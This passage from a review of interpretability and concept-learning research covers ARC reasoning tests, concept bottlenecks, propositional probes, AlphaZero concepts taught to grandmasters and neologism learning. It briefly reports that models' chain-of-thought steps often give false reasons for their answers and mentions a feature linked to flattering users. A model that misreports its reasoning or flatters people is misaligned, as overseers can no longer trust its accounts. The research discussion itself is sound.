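The results are evidence against the strongest form of the idea that good learners arrive at human concepts unaided. These networks needed human judgements, at least to give broad categories as much weight as people do. The networks' similarity structures also became much more like one another after training on those judgements.

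### Compression and categories

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) report in *From Tokens to Thoughts* that language models show nearly the reverse pattern, recovering broad categories fairly well but missing distinctions within them. Their human data come from three 1970s psychology studies, in which people rated how well 1,049 items in 34 categories fit their category. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues compared these data with the word vectors of more than 40 models, the largest with 72 billion weights.

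They first grouped each model's vectors with k-means, using as many clusters as there were human categories. Agreement with the human categories, measured at each model's best layer, averaged about 0.55 across models, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million weights, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models 100 times its size. They then tested whether more typical items have vectors closer to the vector for the category's name. The correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models that generate text.

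Their third comparison uses a *rate-distortion* measure, adapted from the theory of data compression:

L = I(X; C) + β · D

I(X; C) = log₂ N − (1/N) Σ n log₂ n

Here X is the set of N items, C is a way of grouping them, and n is the size of each group. I is the number of bits of information an item's group gives about which item it is, so it is small when the groups are large. D is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group, so it is small when the groups are tight. The constant β, which the researchers set to 1, sets how much D counts relative to I. A low L means the grouping is both simple and tight.

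In an invented example, a model places four animals along a line, with robin at 0, sparrow at 1, penguin at 4 and salmon at 5:

| Grouping | I | D | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, sparrow / penguin, salmon | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Robin, sparrow, penguin / salmon | 0.81 | 2.17 | 2.98 |

The first grouping is the one k-means would find, and the second is the human one. In the real data too, every model's clusters had a lower L than the human categories. The human categories were also more varied internally. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep distinctions that look inefficient but support flexible reasoning.

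The example shows why this conclusion is doubtful. The formula needs a vector for each item, and human categories don't include vectors, so the distances are measured between a model's vectors. K-means groups items to make those same distances small, which gives it an advantage over any grouping that people made for other purposes. A lower L also doesn't necessarily mean stronger compression. In the example, the human grouping needs fewer bits and has a higher L only because the model puts penguins near salmon. The measure shows that people's categories don't follow the geometry of the models' vectors, but not how efficiently people represent those categories.

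The weak typicality correlations don't have this problem, so they are better evidence for a difference within categories.

### Concepts from definitions

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, report a much closer match. They gave the model a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", rather than a single word. Before it came examples of other descriptions, each paired with the right word. The model had to supply "moon", and they used its activations at that point as its vector for the concept. With 24 examples, Llama 3 70B produced exactly the right word 89.5% of the time.

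The vectors assigned 90.6% of the THINGS objects to the right human category, compared with 77.9% for FastText, an older set of word vectors. They also predicted people's ratings on particular scales, such as how fast different animals are, with a median correlation of 0.82 over 52 combinations of category and scale. On the odd-one-out task they agreed with people 52.4% of the time, compared with 43.5% for FastText and a ceiling of about 67.7%. The model did worst where people's choices depended on colour or texture, so a model trained only on text gives too little weight to this kind of property, which vision networks overweight.

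Both studies find that language models recover broad categories. They differ mainly in how they obtain the vectors and what they test them for, so they are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest.

Shani and colleagues' main typicality results come from the input layer, where the model has looked up the word but not yet processed it. (The layers that separated the categories best did even worse on typicality.) Xu and colleagues had the model process a whole description with examples. This difference probably matters a good deal, because old word vectors rival large language models in the first study but fall well behind them in the second. The descriptions may also make the task easier, since a definition of a robin is likely to mention that it is a bird.

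The questions also differ, because similarity to the word "bird" is a single number that mixes everything the model encodes about an item, while a rating for speed concerns one property. A model can encode size, flight and song well enough to predict ratings of each and still combine them differently from the way people do when they judge how typical a bird is.

Language models appear to encode much of what people know about everyday things, but by default they don't organise it the way people do. Xu and colleagues add that a model doesn't necessarily use these vectors when it generates ordinary text.

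### Right answers from unintended rules

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019, tests concepts through puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must make the same change to a new grid. An answer counts only if every cell is right. ConceptARC is a simpler set built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", with 480 test grids.

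Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave it to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all reasoning models from 2025. The models received the grids either as images or as tables of numbers, in which each number stands for a colour. They had to state the rule as well as give the answer, and the researchers sorted the rules into three grades:

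- *intended*, if the rule captures the concept behind the puzzle;
- *unintended*, if it fits the examples in some other way;
- *incorrect*, if it doesn't fit the examples.

In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude produced that rule, but Gemini produced one that ranks the shapes by their number of cells, breaks ties by the colours' arbitrary code numbers, and deletes the first two. Gemini's rule fits the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

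The table covers runs in which the models could also write and run Python code. The three middle columns show grades only for the rules behind correct answers. The last column shows the share of all 480 test grids for which the model stated the intended rule. For number grids, this share was calculated from the published shares. The grades for people, who worked from images in an earlier study, leave out the 19% of rules that were missing or unclear.

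| Solver and format | Correct answers | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Intended, all grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, numbers | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 57.3% |
| Gemini, numbers | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 46.0% |
| Claude, numbers | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 57.5% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% | 40.0% |
| Gemini, images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 23.5% |
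| Claude, images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% | 14.4% |
| People, images | 73% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% | – |

When the grids were given as numbers, o3 answered correctly slightly more often than people did, but 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 9% for people. Claude stated the intended rule as often as o3 but gave far fewer correct answers. When the grids were given as images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they gave the right answer. Many of these failures began with misreading the image. o3 made a visual error on about half of the image puzzles, and Gemini did on 77%. Accuracy therefore overstates how well the models grasp the concepts when the grids are numbers and understates it when they are images.

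Beger and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with people isn't quite fair, because people who saw tables of numbers might also notice patterns in the numbers. The grades also vary from run to run. When each model attempted 48 of the grids three times, its rules received the same grade all three times on only 54–56% of the grids.

### What a high ARC score leaves open

Newer models solve nearly all of the original ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the test, reported in *Claude Opus 5* that one model scored 97.5%. A score this high rules out many explanations, such as lucky guessing. But the test checks only the final grid, so it can't detect an unintended rule that happens to give the right answer.

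The score may also depend on a familiar format. Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?", which leaves every puzzle logically the same. In two runs, GPT-5.2's accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% in both runs to 17% and 13%. Beger and colleagues suspect that training on ARC puzzles has fitted the model to the numerical format. Strings of punctuation may also be harder for a language model to read. Nobody has reported the same test for the models with the highest scores.

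*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) uses more test grids to make unintended rules easier to expose. The researchers generated 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each concept, with ten test grids per puzzle instead of ConceptARC's three. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the eight openly available reasoning models they tested, answered 63.5% of the grids correctly. It scored 83% on puzzles about the centre of a grid, but 36% on "same and different" and 33% on counting.

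Qwen solved at least one of the ten grids for 93% of the puzzles and all ten for 23%. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved all ten only about 1% of the time, so it does master some puzzles. For most of the others, it was right on some grids and wrong on others. Either a rule that only sometimes agrees with the intended one or occasional slips in copying a large grid could produce this pattern. Mondorf and colleagues didn't grade stated rules, so their results can't distinguish these explanations.

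They also showed that a high score doesn't require broad knowledge. They trained a network of only 18 million weights from scratch on the example grids of these puzzles. With three examples per puzzle, it answered 17.6% of the test grids correctly. With 24, it answered 77.4% correctly, more than any of the reasoning models. This network has to learn each new puzzle by training, whereas a person can infer the rule from three examples.

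A model that states an unintended rule may still have the intended concept. A few examples usually fit several rules, and a solver that knows the intended one may still choose a different one. Beger and colleagues ran o3 on the number grids in four settings, with more or less reasoning and with or without Python. It stated the intended rule in at least one setting for 85.8% of the test grids, compared with 57.3% in the single setting shown in the table. For many puzzles, o3 could therefore formulate the human concept but didn't do so consistently.

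A stated rule is also only indirect evidence of how a model reached its answer. Although the rules matched the models' own answer grids in over 90% of the cases examined, including wrong answers, a model could state a matching rule without having used it. It could also represent "inside" internally while describing a path to the edge of the grid.

Mondorf and colleagues therefore recorded Qwen's activations after it had read a puzzle's examples and tested whether puzzles with something in common had similar activations. Their score is the probability that a puzzle is closer to one with the same label than to one with a different label, so chance is 50%. In the layer where grouping was clearest, the score was 73.4% for the action the puzzle requires, such as recolouring or moving an object, and 64.5% for the ConceptARC concept. When they compared only puzzles that looked alike, the score for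 actions was still 71.6%.

Qwen thus groups puzzles with very different rules and layouts by what happens to the objects. People would recognise this abstraction, though it mostly differs from the one the benchmark was built around. But the benchmark's labels aren't a direct record of human thinking, and people sorting the same puzzles might also group many of them by action. Mondorf and colleagues stress that their evidence is correlational. They propose shifting a puzzle's activations towards the cluster for another action to see whether the model then performs that action.

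## Does this structure make networks easier for people to understand?

A representation that separates objects and properties should be easier to understand, because a person can name each part, read its value and change it without affecting the rest. To find out why a network recognised a stop sign, for example, someone could read the parts for the sign's colour and shape, then change red to blue and see whether the answer changes. Most of the evidence for this claim so far is indirect, because it doesn't measure whether people understand the network. Disentanglement scores compare a representation with known factors, and the usual test of a sparse autoencoder's labels uses one language model to check descriptions written by another.

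### Matching a picture with sliders

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested the claim on people. Participants tried to match a target picture by moving sliders, one for each coordinate of a representation, while a decoder redrew their picture. Someone who knows what each slider does should be able to go almost straight to the target.

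They used two artificial datasets, each with five factors. One was dSprites, the plain white shapes described earlier, and the other was Sinelines, curves made by adding a straight line to a sine wave. For each dataset, 15 people recruited online tried three representations in random order, with five targets for each. One representation used the true factors as its sliders. The others came from a VAE and from a plain autoencoder, which has neither the VAE's noise nor its penalty. A target counted as solved at 90% agreement, and participants could move on after 30 seconds. D is the disentanglement score from DCI.

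| Data | Representation | D | Targets solved | Difficulty (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Plain autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | Plain autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

People did far better with the true factors than with the plain autoencoder. D ranks the three representations in the same order as people's success, so it is a reasonable proxy here, but it doesn't capture a large difference between the datasets. The VAE has the same D on both, yet people found it almost as hard as the plain autoencoder on dSprites and about as easy as the true factors on Sinelines. The Sinelines VAE had separate sliders for the line's slope and height, while two of the dSprites VAE's sliders moved the shape diagonally,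 which one participant found confusing.

Another 105 people worked with handwritten digits from MNIST, 15 for each of seven models. With five coordinates, they solved 38% of targets using a plain autoencoder and 62% using a β-TCVAE, a VAE with a penalty on statistical dependence between coordinates. They solved 73% using a version of the β-TCVAE also trained to separate the digit's identity from its style. That version had a row of buttons for choosing the digit, and participants in interviews said this was largely why they found it easy. The best result on realistic data therefore depended on training the network with a category people already had.

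The results of the digit experiment exclude participants who solved none of the seven targets. Only 42% of those who tried a plain autoencoder with ten coordinates stayed in the sample, compared with 88% for the version with digit buttons, so the published gap is probably smaller than the real one.

Participants can match a target without understanding the sliders. In interviews with ten students, some just moved one slider at a time and watched the agreement score, mainly with the plain autoencoder. One said this took so little thought that they could hold a conversation while doing it. With the digit buttons, participants generally knew which slider to move and in which direction, and several independently gave the same slider similar names, such as "rotate" and "skew". These interviews are the best evidence that the success rates reflect understanding.

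A more conventional test gave quite different results. Another 60 people looked at sample pictures and guessed whether a hidden coordinate was low, medium or high. When the samples for Sinelines were sorted into those three groups, people were right 81% of the time with the plain autoencoder and 65% with the true factors. Some true factors made bad questions. For example, a wave's phase looks almost the same at both ends of its range. People could also match pictures by eye without working out what the coordinate meant, so even an experiment with human participants can fail to measure understanding.

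The slider task is itself biased toward disentangled representations, because it rewards changing one property at a time, which is close to what disentanglement means. It doesn't test whether people can predict a network's mistakes or explain its decisions. The representations were also tiny. When the model with digit buttons grew from five coordinates to ten, participants' average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.6 to 2.4 out of 5. Ross and colleagues suspect that people can't understand a representation with 100 coordinates unless only a few matter at once. Sparse autoencoders meet that condition for any one input, but a person still has to know what thousands of entries mean.

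### When a name misleads

Part of a representation can respond to a single property and still mislead the person who names it. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) define a stricter condition than disentanglement, which they call *alignment*. They imagine a person who has a knob for each of their own concepts and watches the network's representation while turning one knob at a time. If the person can tell which knob changes each coordinate, and how the coordinate will change, they can safely name the coordinate after that knob's concept.

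In the simplest version, each coordinate m that a person is meant to understand is a function of one factor g, plus some independent noise:

m = μ(g, noise)

Alignment then requires two things:

- as long as g stays fixed, forced changes to the other factors leave m unchanged;
- as g increases, the average value of m always rises or always falls.

Marconato and colleagues prove that the first requirement is equivalent to disentanglement. Disentanglement doesn't limit the function μ, so a perfectly disentangled representation can still fail the second requirement.

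Suppose a picture has five levels of brightness, and two networks each encode brightness in one coordinate:

| Brightness | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered coordinate | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Shuffled coordinate | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Both coordinates depend on brightness alone, and a flexible probe can recover the exact level from either. If each network's other coordinates also encode one factor each, just as exactly, both networks can get perfect scores for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. But someone who names the shuffled coordinate "brightness" and raises it from 1 to 5 will see brightness levels of 4, 1, 3, 5 and 2. An explanation that a picture scored 5 for brightness would describe a rather dark picture, with an actual brightness level of 2.

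A linear probe would detect the problem, because the shuffled values have no correlation with brightness. But it would also give the ordered coordinate an imperfect score (an R² of 0.87), even though that coordinate meets the definition of alignment. Marconato and colleagues therefore recommend testing the two requirements separately. For the second, they suggest checking whether larger changes in the factor generally go with larger changes in the representation.

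Names can also fail because people have no concept for the factor. Whitney (2016), in *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models*, suggests that the best single variable for predicting share prices might blend public opinion, consumer confidence and the chance of a rise in interest rates. A representation with a separate coordinate for each would be easier to understand, but it might describe the data less well. Conversely, a person may rely on a concept that isn't one of the causes. Marconato and colleagues point out that most people judge an apple by its redness and know nothing about the biological processes that make it ripe. A representation therefore has to be aligned with a particular person's concepts, and a doctor and a patient may need different explanations of the same diagnosis.

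Changing one part of a network at a time can give results people don't expect when concepts affect each other. For example, anyone who knows that hot metal glows expects its colour to change with its temperature. If a network has well-aligned coordinates for both but no link between them, raising the temperature coordinate leaves the colour coordinate unchanged, and the person's prediction is wrong. In such cases, the network's parts need the same causal relations as the person's concepts.

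Marconato and colleagues offer a theory of what communication requires, but they don't test it on people. For properties that need several coordinates, such as a position in polar form, they no longer require that the mapping always rises or always falls, only that a person can simulate it in their head. They say that user studies would have to establish which mappings meet this requirement. They note that perfect alignment doesn't guarantee understanding, since people can be confused or overloaded, and that approximate alignment is often enough.

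### Concept bottlenecks

Instead of looking for named parts in a finished network, researchers can require a network to make its decisions through them. A *concept bottleneck model*, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, first converts an image into scores for named concepts and then predicts the answer from those scores alone, usually with a linear layer:

score for a class = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b

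Each c is a concept score and each w is a learned weight. If "zebra" has a weight of 2 for stripes and 1 for hooves, a photograph that scores 0.9 for stripes and 0.8 for hooves gets 1.8 from the stripes and 0.8 from the hooves, and these contributions are the explanation. A user who sees that the animal has no stripes can set that score to 0, and the prediction will change accordingly. Unlike a probe's output, the scores are certain to be used, because the final layer receives nothing else.

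The meaning of the scores is less certain, because of a problem called *leakage*. Suppose a network has to tell cats from dogs using only "has a tail" and "has fur", which are true of most cats and dogs. If the tail score is 0.93 for cats and 0.97 for dogs, a final layer with a weight of 50 on that score and a constant of −47.5 gives cats −1 and dogs +1. This separates them perfectly, but the resulting explanation is that the animal is a dog because it has a tail. Checking the scores against concept labels wouldn't reveal the problem, because both scores correctly indicate a tail.

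Leakage also occurs when people have labelled every concept the network is supposed to learn. In an experiment that Marconato and colleagues describe, a network learned to predict the shape and size of dSprites figures, all in the centre of the picture. Researchers then froze the network and moved the figures towards the top-right or bottom-left corner. A classifier that received only the concept scores predicted which corner a figure was near with better-than-chance accuracy, although neither shape nor size depends on position.

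Marconato and colleagues measure leakage by how much the concept scores improve the best possible prediction of something they shouldn't contain. With two equally likely corners, the best prediction without the scores gives each a probability of 50%, for an average log loss of one bit per figure. If the scores allow predictions that are made with 80% confidence and are right 80% of the time, the loss falls to 0.72 bits, so the leakage is 0.28 bits. Marconato and colleagues prove that leakage is zero if the scores contain no information about the excluded factors, which alignment ensures. But zero leakage for one prediction doesn't rule out leakage for others. For example, scores that leak only a figure's horizontal position wouldn't help predict its height.

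Other researchers attribute leakage to using continuous scores for yes-or-no concepts. Rounding the scores would remove the signal in the tail example, since both would become 1. Marconato and colleagues reply that leakage ultimately comes from failing to separate the named concepts from everything else.

### Adding objects to the bottleneck

Most bottleneck models for photographs give one list of concepts for the whole image, so they cannot describe a scene object by object. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) adds an object detector, which proposes boxes around objects. SpLiCE, which turns CLIP's image vectors into short weighted lists of words, then produces one list for the whole image and one for each box. The model combines these lists and passes them to a linear layer.

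The researchers tested it on several collections, including one of their own, COCOLogic. Its ten classes follow logical rules about the objects in a photograph. Some rules depend on how many objects are present or on which are absent. One class is "pair of pets". The table shows accuracy on COCOLogic and on SUN397, a collection of scenes such as deserts and mountains.

| Model | COCOLogic | SUN397 |
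|---|---|---|
| Whole image only | 58.8% | 74.8% |
| Whole image, with as many active concepts as the object version | 60.0% | 74.9% |
| Objects from SAM | 62.4% | 75.1% |
| Objects from Mask R-CNN | 68.8% | 75.3% |

Objects help most when the task is about objects, but the largest improvement depends on Mask R-CNN, a detector trained on labelled examples of the same categories COCOLogic uses. With SAM, the general segmentation model discussed earlier, the gain over a whole-image model with the same number of concepts is only 2.4 points.

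The boxes make the explanations more specific. For one photograph, they added a fork and a wine glass that the description of the whole image had missed. For another, they showed two pelicans where the whole-image description listed only "pelican". A user can therefore check what the model detected in a particular box, which a single list for the whole image does not allow.

That link may not survive to the final decision, depending on how the model combines the lists. If the model adds them up, the binding problem returns, because the totals don't show which box each concept came from. Keeping a separate list for each box avoids this, but it was generally less accurate than adding the lists or taking each concept's highest score. This is probably because the final layer then has many more inputs to learn from. Users may have to choose between the most accurate version and the one whose reasons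 they can trace to objects.

The researchers use examples to illustrate how these explanations help people understand, but the accuracy figures don't measure whether people understand them better. The words in an explanation may also be wrong, since small boxes sometimes produce irrelevant concepts. The researchers also cite a 2025 study by Nicola Debole and colleagues, which found that bottlenecks trained with help from vision-language models can predict well even when their concepts match experts' labels poorly.

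### From concepts to statements

A list of concepts leaves out what a system takes to be true and what it is trying to do. The philosopher David Chalmers makes this objection to much of interpretability research in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". To tell these apart, a researcher has to identify the *proposition*, a complete statement that can be true or false. The researcher also has to identify what Chalmers calls the system's *attitude* to the proposition, because a system that represents "a war has started" might believe it, want it or suppose it for the sake of argument.

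Chalmers's proposed goal is a *thought log*, a running list of a system's main propositional attitudes. A chess program's log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win. He argues from the way people explain each other's actions, through beliefs and desires. This is a reason to expect people to understand such logs, but he doesn't measure whether they do. To avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, he allows attitudes in a thin sense, the sense in which a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees.

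Chalmers asks whether each current method relies on what causes an internal state or on what the state goes on to do, which is roughly the difference between presence and use. *Causal tracing* relies on what the state does. Researchers scramble a language model's activations for "The Eiffel Tower" in an unfinished sentence about where the tower is, then restore the original activations piece by piece to find which ones bring back the answer "Paris". They can then edit the layer they find to make the model answer "Rome" and recommend flights to Rome for anyone who wants to see the tower. But when asked about a tower in Rome, the edited model doesn't mention the Eiffel Tower. The edit seems to have changed a link between particular words rather than a general belief about where the tower is.

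Probes can also be trained on whole statements. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, used texts that begin by describing the contents of several beakers. Their probe expressed each possible final state as an English phrase, such as one saying that the second beaker held a certain amount of a certain colour, and encoded the phrase with a language model. It then compared each encoding with the activations at the words that had introduced that beaker, and chose the best match. Chalmers treats this probe and the ones for Othello-GPT's board as real examples of reading propositions. These probes are limited because researchers have to choose the statements in advance and know which are true to train them. That is easy for beakers and board games but hard for most of what people discuss with a language model.

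Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of concepts in advance, so Chalmers thinks they are better suited to a log. An autoencoder that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. But no set of features could include one for every possible statement, and a feature that is active when the model flatters its user may reflect a habit of flattering rather than a concept of flattery. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, already comes in sentences and can include goals. However, the steps often give false reasons for the model's answer and leave out a good deal.

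### Reading statements by their bindings

In 2024, Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt proposed *propositional probes*, which build statements from smaller parts. As Chalmers describes the method, one probe identifies the names in a text and another identifies the countries. A binding probe then matches each name with a country to produce statements such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). The binding probe uses the binding IDs that Feng and Steinhardt had found earlier. Words that belong together have similar values in a small subspace of the activations, which lets the probe match them.

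Suppose that subspace has two dimensions, and a text about Alice, who lives in France, and Bob, who lives in Thailand, produces these values:

| | France (0.9, 0.1) | Thailand (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice (1, 0)** | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| **Bob (0, 1)** | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Each cell is the inner product of the two words' values. Taking the highest in each row gives LivesIn(Alice, France) and LivesIn(Bob, Thailand).

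Building statements from parts takes much less work than probing for each statement separately. With 100 names and 100 countries, a method with one probe for every possible statement about who lives where would need 10,000 probes. This method only needs to recognise 200 words and one kind of binding. It is the clearest case so far in which structure inside a network yields something close to an ordinary sentence.

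Chalmers considers the method promising but highly regimented. The researcher decides beforehand that the text is about people and where they live. Binding alone presumably wouldn't distinguish a text in which Greg lives in Italy from one in which he has just left it, because "Greg" and "Italy" are bound together in both. A binding probe might also pair the wrong words in the middle of the longer lists discussed earlier, where models' position codes become less distinct.

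The method also doesn't identify the model's attitude toward a proposition. LivesIn(Greg, Italy) could be something the model treats as fact, a detail of a story it is writing, or a claim it has been asked to defend. Training a probe to tell goals from beliefs would require examples in which researchers already know the model's goals, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to get such examples.

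## Can people and models communicate about concepts that have no name?

Concept bottlenecks, feature labels and propositional probes all describe a network in words that people already have. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that those words can't accurately describe some of what a network has learned. They assume that people and machines each have concepts the other lacks, and they expect even concepts that seem shared to differ on closer inspection. VGG-16's "animal" dimension is one such case, since it was also high for cages.

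One proposal is to invent words, or *neologisms*. Researchers found a unit in a language network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". That name encourages people to assume that the unit matches human sentiment, whereas a new word would remind them that nobody has checked. People can also combine a new word with other words, as in "houseboat", but they can't do that with a paragraph of explanation.

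Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description in ordinary words may exist for any concept, but argue that it would be too cumbersome to use. Despite the paper's title, then, their claim is a practical one. A more serious worry is that people could have a new word for a concept and still not understand it. Hewitt and colleagues concede this, and add that a neologism works only if the learner is able to grasp the concept. Someone who has understood a concept should be able to apply it to new cases, and researchers have tested whether chess players can do this.

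### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. It combines a network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside AlphaZero for concepts that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

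For any position, the search produces a preferred line of play and others that it rates lower. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction v in the network's activations, and looked for directions that separate the preferred line from a rejected one at every step:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every step t

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations on the preferred and rejected lines. The norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and keeping it small favours a vector with few non-zero entries. The problem is *convex*, so any locally best solution is also the best overall. If the preferred line avoids something instead of bringing it about, the inequality is reversed.

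A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, so a useful version needs a minimum difference. Suppose that minimum is 2, and that subtracting the rejected line's activations from the preferred line's gives (2, 0) at the first step and (2, −1) at the second. The vectors (1, 0) and (1.5, 1) both qualify. The solver returns (1, 0) because its entries add up to 1, while those of (1.5, 1) add up to 2.5.

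This procedure needs no human labels, but many of the vectors it finds represent familiar concepts or fit only one position. To make new concepts more likely, Schut and colleagues used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. They then applied two filters.

The filter for *teachability* used a weaker player as a student. For each vector, the researchers collected other positions where the same inequalities held. They chose an early version of AlphaZero that rarely picked the final version's move in these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. Students trained on a concept's positions improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They also improved more on random test positions, so part of the benefit may come from the concept's positions being more instructive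 in general. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

To filter for *novelty*, the researchers tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions of variation in the network's activations, first for AlphaZero's games and then for grandmasters' games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's games gave the closer match no matter how many directions they used. This removed a further 27.1% of the remaining vectors. A vector that passes is more typical of AlphaZero's play than of people's, though some players might still know the idea.

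The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles drawn from three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles from the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
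| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **Total** | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and their combined success rate rose from 25% to 47%. Scores went up on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a published standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If every score changed by a whole number of puzzles, these counts imply a standard error of at least 0.32, so the gain is less certain than the published figure implies.

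It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. All of them saw AlphaZero's solutions, so there was no comparison group that studied something else. Schut and colleagues point out that the solutions may have prompted the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. They think grandmasters are less open to such prompting because grandmasters already search for unobvious ideas, and they describe the result as a proof of concept. A second group that studied equally surprising moves from unrelated concepts would help show whether the players learned the specific concepts.

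One concept shows how hard it can be to say what a person has learned from AlphaZero. In one puzzle for this concept, the grandmaster made the natural move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked a black pawn to advance to h6, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance exposes Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen later and have the better position. Without that advance, White would be lost. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares the sacrifice of a pawn in front of White's own king.

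The grandmaster solved none of this concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two of the four afterwards. Schut and colleagues roughly describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, but admit that it isn't clear exactly what unites the examples. If the grandmaster did learn the concept, the examples conveyed something that no existing or new word had captured. A name might have made the concept easier to discuss, but would not have taught it to the grandmaster.

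### Human concepts inside chess networks

Novel concepts may be only a small part of what chess networks encode. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes can accurately read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations. AlphaZero's training included no human games and did not reward human-like play, which suggests that the game itself favours some of the concepts people use.

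In a chess model, human concepts may matter less in the layers closest to the choice of move. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. They interpret this as a drift towards "alien" representations. The deeper layers might instead encode the same concepts in a form that their methods detect less well.

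High accuracy in early layers may also be misleading, because in ordinary games a concept usually appears with certain arrangements of pieces. A probe might have learned to recognise a common opening rather than control of the centre. Lomasov and colleagues therefore assembled 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places and so makes memorised openings useless. Experts labelled the positions for six concepts. A probe that works on ordinary positions but fails on these has probably learned the familiar patterns. A similar check would be useful in the grandmaster study, since its new puzzles came from the same source as the ones used for teaching.

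### Teaching a model a new word

People can also communicate concepts to models. A language model looks up a vector for each word, called the word's *embedding*, before its first layer. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added one new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, and trained only that word's embedding.

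The training examples define the word by its use. Each consists of a question, the request "Give me a … answer" with the new word in the gap, and an answer that fits the intended concept, such as a single sentence. The model's ordinary answer serves as an example of what to avoid. The researchers used 2,100 examples for each concept and started the new word's embedding from that of an unrelated word such as "accurate".

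Hewitt and colleagues then asked the model what the new word meant. No training example contained a definition, yet the model often produced a sensible one. For a word that stood for wrong answers, it described replies that were incomplete or incoherent, "like a digital shrug". The description could be a guess, so they introduced *plug-in evaluation*. They put the description into the prompt in place of the new word and checked whether it changed the answers in the same way as the new word had.

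The score is the share of the distance between ordinary answers and training answers that the prompt covers:

(score with the prompt − ordinary score) / (training score − ordinary score)

For example, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the single-sentence training answers averaged 1.2. A prompt that brings the average down to 22 sentences therefore scores 50%. The last column of the table gives the most effective single-word synonym that the model suggested.

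| Intended concept | New word | Model's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% |
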